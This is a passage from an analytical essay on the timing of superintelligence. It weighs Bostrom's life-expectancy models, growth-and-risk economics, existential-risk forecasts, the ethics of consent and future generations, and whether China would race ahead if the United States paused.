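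If safety research makes the transition to advanced AI less dangerous over time, waiting reduces this step risk, but the state risks from other global dangers add up in the meantime. Bostrom's heart patient could likewise wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

Natural state risks are tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that nature has less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. The argument for AI therefore rests on dangers that people create. Some of these are step risks too, such as a new weapon that becomes a threat only when somebody invents it. Superintelligence would probably speed up invention, so humanity might face several such steps in quick succession, though it would have a powerful adviser if the system was aligned.

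### The argument that growth brings safety

Bostrom planned to work out what timing would minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent ruin. He set this aside and says it might never get done. Economists who study growth have taken the question further.

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils". *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, his paper, models a society that already has technology that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on protection. The danger first rises and then falls, in the inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but brings forward the decline. Marginal Revolution's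 *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes his conclusion that faster growth reduces the total risk, "the area under the risk curve".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a simpler effect that doesn't depend on wealth. If the danger depends on which technologies exist, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. Standing still is the worst choice because the yearly risk accumulates, as in MacAskill's argument. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and after enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

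Their main model gives the yearly danger as

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety, and δ̄ is a constant. The danger rises with better technology and falls as people sacrifice more for safety. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two things are true. First, β must exceed α, which means a society could reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. Second, each doubling of consumption must benefit people less than the last.

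In their illustrative simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would avoid a decade of risk, about 1.1% in total, and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself carried a risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good.

A superintelligence that ended the danger altogether would be worth much more. If the only alternative were never to build it, people in the simulated world should accept an AI risk of up to 35%. But if they could build it a year later, they would lose only about 0.1% by waiting. So the argument against giving up superintelligence forever can be strong even when the argument against a short delay is weak.

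### What the growth argument leaves out

In a comment quoted in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that the 2020 model treats safety policy as a single decision by humanity as a whole. Real governments bear the full cost of their own precautions while other countries share the benefit, and they may spend new wealth on weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume ideal policy, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

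According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model linked danger to consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version largely resolves this objection, because technology directly raises the danger in its main equation.

A harder problem in applying the argument to AI is that it assumes all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and a catastrophe that humanity might have avoided becomes certain. AI could create such an imbalance if it helped people design pathogens in days while vaccines still took months to test.

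The argument is also weaker for step risks. If a dangerous experiment is going to happen anyway, doing it sooner doesn't make it safer, and doing many at once may make each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The revision adds, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that there can be a limit beyond which faster growth makes humanity less safe.

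The research is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to building superintelligence quickly. It also doesn't support Andreessen's hostility to slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention his manifesto and say that their paper gives no reason to avoid strict regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to adopt strict regulation of dangerous technology sooner.

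### How large the other dangers are

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 17%. Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review that AI accounts for about ten of those percentage points. A danger that AI creates can't be a reason to build AI, so the necessity argument has to rely on the other risks, which make up about seven points.

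Subtracting AI's one in ten from the total of one in six leaves one in 15, or 6.7%. Ord's separate estimates for the non-AI risks add up to slightly more, about 9%. He gives one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity, one in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian regimes, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. More than half of the non-AI risk comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, which are the hardest to check.

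Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, suspects that even this range is too precise.

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a second set of estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither group changed its views much. Rose Hadshar, writing with the organisers, gives the median forecasts for AI and the superforecasters' totals. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' totals.

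| Forecast | All causes | AI | Everything else | Everything else, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 16.7% | 10% | 6.7% | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.008% |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 9.05% | 2.13% | 6.9% | 0.09% |
| Experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 0.11% |

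*In the tournament, extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last two columns are worked out from the others and are rough, because medians from separate questions do not add up exactly and the experts' AI figures come only from AI specialists.*

AI accounts for between about a quarter and three-fifths of the total forecast risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but gave it only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. They gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. The protection argument is therefore stronger when it covers disasters that most people would survive, but estimates of AI risk must then include such disasters too.

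Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, but the superforecasters may have done well partly because they belong to a small community and already knew each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, which gives little reason to prefer one group's long-range figures.

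The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to AI risk today. Even then, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

### What a year's delay costs

Let *h* be the yearly risk from everything except AI, *r* the risk of building superintelligence today, and *d* the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce *r*. Suppose also that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers at once, which is generous to the argument for building it. People who build now avoid catastrophe with probability 1 − r. If they wait a year, the probability is (1 − h)(1 − r + d). Waiting is better when

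d > h(1 − r) / (1 − h)

For small risks, this means *d* must be larger than about *h*. On Ord's figures, a year's delay improves humanity's chances if it lowers AI risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.93%.

Because Ord's figures are so uncertain, the table shows what happens if the yearly danger is ten times smaller or larger. It assumes that AI risk starts at 10% and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

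| Yearly risk from other dangers | The same risk over a century | Fall in AI risk that justifies the first year of delay | Best delay | AI risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007% | 0.7% | 0.006 points | 48 years | 0.06% |
| 0.07% | 6.8% | 0.06 points | 26 years | 0.6% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 0.6 points | 4 years | 6.6% |

Some delay is worthwhile even if the other dangers are ten times as large as Ord's figures imply. But this result depends heavily on steady progress in safety. If safety work removed only 1% of the remaining AI risk each year, the first year would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would still justify waiting in the top two rows, but not in the bottom one. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, waiting would only add danger.

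The best delay is shorter if the other dangers grow, as Bostrom expects, and longer if a superintelligence would leave some of them in place. The calculation also counts only humanity's survival, and delay is much worse for people now alive because they age during it.

### Whether AI is making the other dangers worse

AI may make the world more dangerous before it can protect everyone. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could help more people make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. He thinks if global death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

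Anthropic's block on biology questions in Fable 5 and the Hugging Face incident, both in 2026, give some support to this worry. But defenders can also use AI's skill in biology and hacking to design vaccines or to find and fix weaknesses in software. Defenders have the harder task, because an attacker may need only one weakness and a new vaccine has to reach billions of people. Neither event shows how the overall balance between attackers and defenders is changing.

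Bostrom treats the added danger as a reason to keep any pause short once AI reaches this level. It could equally be a reason to keep dangerous abilities out of widely available models. Any pandemic risk that comes from AI also has to be left out of the case for building AI in the first place, just like the risk of losing control.

Targeted defences could remove much of the remaining danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also mention monitoring wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak early regardless of which laboratory it came from. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or just over a cent per person. They consider this a large underestimate because it leaves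 out regulation and work with wider aims, but there is clearly room to spend more.

Nuclear war is more a political problem than a technical one. An AI adviser might help governments find agreements they would otherwise miss, but only if they trusted it. A superintelligence controlled by one country might frighten that country's rivals more than it reassured them. Governments can also reduce the risk through arms control and better safeguards against false alarms, neither of which requires superintelligence.

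General AI's advantage is clearest against unforeseen dangers, because people can't prepare specific defences against them. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for this category over the next century comes to about 0.03% a year. If targeted defences dealt with the other non-AI dangers, a year's delay would improve humanity's chances as long as it lowered AI risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

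## How much AI risk, and how much delay, the benefits could justify

If all that matters is whether humanity survives, waiting a few decades for safer AI can be worthwhile. But well over a billion people now alive would die during that wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, considering what would be best for people who already exist and leaving out the interests of people who might come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, but those same people are already on course to die of ordinary causes.

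### Where the 97% limit comes from

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, using his figures of 40 remaining years without it and 1,400 with it. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below about 97%. The general condition also allows for quality of life:

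x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here *m0* is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m1* is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%), and *q0* and *q1* are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so the condition compares two quality-adjusted life expectancies. If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence did not cure ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

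Critics focused on the 97% figure. Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" based on this model would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level under the given assumptions. He also says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

A single change of assumption more than halves the limit. The simple model treats a year of life a thousand years from now as worth just as much as next year, whereas many people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 50 years away counts for about 22% as much as one today, and a year of life a century away counts for 5%. With a constant death rate *m*, all of a person's remaining years are then worth 1/(m + 0.03):

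Without superintelligence: 1 / (0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2

After a successful launch: 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6

Launching is now better only if (1 − x) × 32.6 is more than 18.2, so *x* must be below about 44%.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest AI risk at which launching helps, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
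| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1 billion years | Almost 100% | 45% |

When one reader complained that the 1,400-year figure seemed arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. With discounting, it hardly matters whether people would live for 1,400 years or a billion, but it matters much more whether superintelligence would cure ageing at all.

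The constant death rate is a bigger simplification than it looks. Most people will die old, so a fixed number of remaining years describes their prospects better than a 2.5% chance of dying every year. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, those years would be worth 23.3 after discounting, and the limit would fall to 28%, just above the top of Amodei's 10–25% range for a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

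### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also works out the best date. In this model, AI risk starts at some level, and safety work removes a fixed share of what remains each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but a person may die before it happens. The two effects balance when AI risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

where *s* is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. At that rate the formula gives 19%. If AI risk is already lower than this, waiting shortens life expectancy.

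| Share of AI risk removed each year | Launch at once if AI risk is below | Best delay if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

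*The delays are Bostrom's, without discounting. The second column follows from his formula.*

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, waiting makes a person too little safer to make up for the chance of dying before the launch. If they remove 90% a year, nearly all the risk is gone in two years, and waiting longer adds little safety. The longest delays are justified at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but takes many years to remove most of the risk.

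Discounting lengthens many of these delays. For an AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. For a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years. Expecting a better life afterwards shortens the delay, but only up to a point, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% annual fall in AI risk, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good that life might be.

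Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He allows for this risk aversion by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics, and finds that the best delays become moderately longer. The adjustment is mild, since someone with that attitude would still take the coin flip if heads multiplied the value of their remaining life by more than about 2.6. People who would refuse even that bet should want to wait longer than his tables suggest.

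Waiting well past the best date can also reduce the risk of extinction substantially while lowering life expectancy only slightly. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is eight months. Life expectancy is then about 1,121 years, and the launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone. After a five-year wait, life expectancy would be 1,094 years and the risk 12%, so a person would give up less than 3% of their life expectancy to cut the risk by more than a third. After ten years, the figures would be 1,023 years and 7%.

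The best launch date also differs from person to person. With the same rate of safety progress and no discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should prefer to launch once AI risk fell to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait until it fell to 13%. Bostrom adds that the poor and the miserable have less to lose, so under a policy that gives priority to the worst-off, the launch would come sooner.

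Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That view would favour the young and justify much longer delays. He argues that much of what people dislike about old age is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

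### Moving quickly to AGI, then pausing

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before anyone has AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their work, so he expects a "safety windfall".

In one scenario, AI risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The first 16 months remove nearly half the risk. The best pause lasts under four months if AI risk is 5% when AGI arrives, 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it is 80%.

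The model's best plan is riskier when people can also choose how fast to reach AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during that time. The best plan is then to skip the ten years entirely, if possible, and pause for 16 months before launch. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". AI risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 16% if developers took the full ten years and then paused for 16 months. The plan therefore adds ten percentage points of extinction risk to avoid ten more years of deaths from ordinary causes.

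Hurrying to AGI is worthwhile only if developers actually pause before deploying it. In this example, those who deployed it immediately would launch at the full 50% risk. The model also assumes that the only harm from hurrying is the safety research left undone, but rushed developers may also make avoidable mistakes. The competition that helps developers go fast also makes it hard for them to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that any developer's lead is probably a few months, much shorter than the pause his scenario recommends. The delay Anthropic disclosed in November was at least six weeks and came before training a model rather than before deploying one.

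For cases where nobody knows how dangerous the system is, he also proposes launching sooner if it passes safety tests and later if it fails. In his simulation, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both cases, but only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

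### How a pause could backfire

This model assumes that a pause stops deployment on the chosen day and ends when it should, but Bostrom warns that real pauses may do neither. If one comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Rules written in haste could produce paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers were forbidden to train new models, AI abilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, and nobody would be ready.

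A pause might also never end. The people who control deployment will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors.

These dangers depend on who pauses. A leading developer can use up its lead on extra precautions, and that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban with good verification could prevent secret military work, but Bostrom fears that it might become permanent because there would be nowhere left to develop AI. He is more hopeful about a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

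One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail. The commenter argued that a successful pause would also restrict chips and algorithm research, and would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. This is a fair answer to the worry about a sudden leap, but not to the worry about permanence, since people may never agree. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so his list is a reason to design pauses carefully, but it cannot show that pauses do more harm than good.

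### Humanity's survival as the only goal

Binder (2021) built an earlier and simpler timing model, which Bostrom cites, for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The best time to launch is when the chance that superintelligence turns out well is growing, in percentage terms, at exactly the same rate as the yearly risk from other dangers. If that yearly risk is *h*, and AI risk falls at the rate *s*, this happens when AI risk reaches

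h / (h + s)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with the risk of extinction in place of one person's risk of death. If the other dangers total 0.07% a year, as Ord's figures imply, and safety work removes 10% of AI risk a year, the result is about 0.67%, compared with 19% from Bostrom's formula. The gap is almost entirely because a person is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

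### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

Jones, whose work on shrinking populations raised the prospect of economic stagnation, has also asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines that AI makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In one version, as described by Stanford's business school, each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of ending the world, and people have to decide how long to keep using it.

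How much risk the benefits could justify depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, but when it is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can't rise above a certain level however wealthy the person becomes. Jones finds that people with a γ of 1 could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while those with a γ of 2 or more should be far more cautious.

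For example, suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of death each year, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra wealth. They should stop using AI once the ratio reaches ten, when the 1% risk of death cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. This takes 40 years if γ is 1, but less than five if γ is 2.

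| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Jones extends the caution even to a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive, as long as well-being has a ceiling. With a γ of 2 in this example, infinite consumption would raise a person's well-being by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay flat, a single gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking only if the AI risk were below about 14%.

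In Jones's model, much more risk is acceptable when AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of healthy life lose value much more slowly than extra possessions do. Ending disease and ageing, if AI could do it, would therefore justify far more risk than ending economic stagnation.

### Future generations

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it ignores everyone who might live later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In one earlier paper, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Häggström calls the sentence in which Bostrom restricts himself to existing people a "deniability clause" and says it lets Bostrom publish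 alarming conclusions and then disown them as mere calculations.

On LessWrong, the commenter habryka compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, includes a similar complaint that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it.

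Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible set of values, and he said philosophers often examine one part at a time. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist, because they spend far more on today's public services than on nuclear waste or the climate.

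One of his defenders added that if each of the countless people who might live in future has significant weight, the billions alive today count for almost nothing by comparison. This is a problem for the strongest forms of longtermism, but a person can reject those and still think it matters whether humanity continues. Governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change, even if they spend too little, and very few politicians would be indifferent to humanity ending with the present generation.

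Even modest concern for the future makes the recommended delays much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. Every recommended delay was then at least four years. With a 20% AI risk falling by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

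Another way to include the future is to give humanity's continued existence a value of its own. If it matters as much as the 1,400-year lives of everyone now alive, the AI risk below which launching at once is best falls from 19% to about 10%. If it matters ten times as much, that limit falls to about 2%. Nobody knows the right weight, but few people would set it to zero, as the person-affecting view does.

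### Consent and what people want besides more years

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Even he considers it excessive to require everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he suspects most would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

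Jan Kulveit raised a related objection on LessWrong. He argued that in real surgery the patient decides, whereas in Bostrom's calculation a planner does, and that the calculation leaves out much of what patients care about, such as their children being happy, the world continuing and their surroundings making sense to them. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal process. He added that he had considered love for children, and that people also love their elderly parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

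His defence of the analysis is reasonable, but it doesn't fix the surgery comparison. Patients can accept or refuse an operation without deciding for anyone else, whereas superintelligence also puts those who refuse it at risk. The best date for it also depends so much on a person's age and health that no one person's interests could settle the matter. That makes some form of collective consent more important, though Häggström doesn't explain how the world could hold such a vote.

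Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows AI risk to mean the share of humanity that would die. On that reading, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% more than 1,400 years of life each would be justified under the simple model. Bostrom replied that the model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. Most people would agree, but they would then be judging the launch by moral rules that his life-expectancy calculation leaves out. Those rules might also forbid imposing a large risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.

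The benefits might also reach only a few people. If a successful launch raised life expectancy to 1,400 years for a tenth of humanity and changed nothing for the rest, the average would be 176 years and the 97% limit would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would fall to 25%.

Some outcomes could be worse than death. A commenter called cousin_it fears that the powerful might use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Suppose there is some chance of living 1,400 years in a life as bad as the hoped-for life is good. Each percentage point of that chance lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by two points, because people would lose the good life and also endure the bad one. History is a good reason to take this fear seriously, although machines that did all the work would remove the economic motive for servitude.

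### Whether delay forfeits the cure or postpones it

In Bostrom's model, each year's delay greatly reduces life expectancy because people who die before the launch never get the cure, while survivors only get it later. If AI carried no risk, a one-year delay would reduce the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years, because they would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing 1,400 years of life.

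Bostrom's formula uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population annually. The current rate is low because humanity is fairly young, and it will rise as today's population ages. Spreading deaths evenly, as the formula does, places too many of them in the early years. It implies that about 39% of people now alive, more than three billion, would die during a 20-year delay, compared with about 1.2 billion at today's rate.

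This matters most for short delays, which are the ones he usually recommends. If safety work removes 10% of AI risk a year, using the actual death rate in his formula lowers the risk below which it is best to launch at once from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about ten years, even after allowing for the population's ageing. That result counts only the interests of people now alive and includes no discounting.

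Medical progress could further reduce the number of people who die while waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. Fifty years of waiting would then involve fewer deaths than ten years do now, and most people alive could expect to see a much safer launch. One LessWrong critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, despite saying that it would change the best launch date considerably. Bostrom offered no number in reply, but agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might bring about that progress, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late. But if the best narrow systems can already speed up research on ageing, a pause in frontier development need not interrupt that work.

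## Whether China would build it first if the United States slowed down

Bostrom's calculations of how long to wait assume that nobody launches superintelligence in the meantime. If American developers held back while Chinese developers continued, the delay might change who launched it without making the launch any safer. People who oppose slowing down on these grounds claim that China wants superintelligence, that it could build it first, and that this would be a disaster.

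### How its holders state the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who studied growth and existential risk before working at OpenAI, made all three claims in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the advantage American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991, and that a dictatorship with such a lead might last forever. He also thought a lead would make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the leading country could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

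The US-China commission had similar fears when it called for a Manhattan Project for AGI later that year. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 describes a broader race, which a country could lose even if nobody built superintelligence. In that race, the country with the largest AI industry sets global standards and gains economic and military benefits.

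Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, makes the strongest claim about the consequence of falling behind. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), he argues that the United States could always have caught up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but that AI is different because better AI builds better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in such a constantly improving technology might never catch up.

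Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has not tightened them, and Chinese companies have caught up.

### What China says and pays for

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear evidence of a race in China's public statements or conduct. They also cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing.

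Government policy mostly supports them. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe a strategy of rapid adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports to the developing world. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. If a chip shortage explains much of their restraint, that restraint could end once they have enough chips.

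The evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes mainly from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and described a three-stage route beyond it, in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud computing, and Wu promised to spend more. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has also said that the company's goal is AGI. The Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take AGI seriously as early as April 2023, though it also mentioned the risks.

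Wu sells computing power, so his roadmap is partly advertising, but so are many American forecasts. Planned spending is probably a better guide. Alibaba's three-year commitment is about a sixth of what the big American AI companies committed in 2025 alone. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, lets anyone download its best models, which it probably wouldn't do if it hoped to dominate the world with them. Alibaba, however, keeps its flagship models closed.

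This evidence would not reveal a secret programme, and plans can change. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. China could also overtake a country that has stopped without seeking superintelligence, because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep improving their models whatever the government wants. Good evidence that China isn't racing today is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay behind.

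### How many months behind

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July cast doubt on earlier estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the ranking site Arena, said Chinese open models used to trail the best American ones by six to nine months and might now trail by only two or three. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead at six to 12 months. Both estimates come from Bloomberg, as relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

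In November, the technology writer Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that China was six to nine months behind the United States in AI. Restrictions that the United States imposed that month could widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a lag of up to nine months.

How close Chinese models are to American ones depends partly on the test. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% in a joint test of hacking ability by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In October, The Next Web reported that Moonshot's next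 model had more than doubled K3's score on another hacking test.

The American lead, measured in months, roughly indicates how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. Suppose China would need nine months to reach today's American frontier. If American developers stopped, China would catch up in that time. If they continued at half China's speed, it would take 18 months. With a three-month lead, these times would be three and six months. The 26-year delay that looked best for humanity's survival on Ord's figures is far longer than any American lead.

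### Chips

Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, and China has much less of it than the United States. In May 2025 Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Some of the difference depends on whether analysts count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

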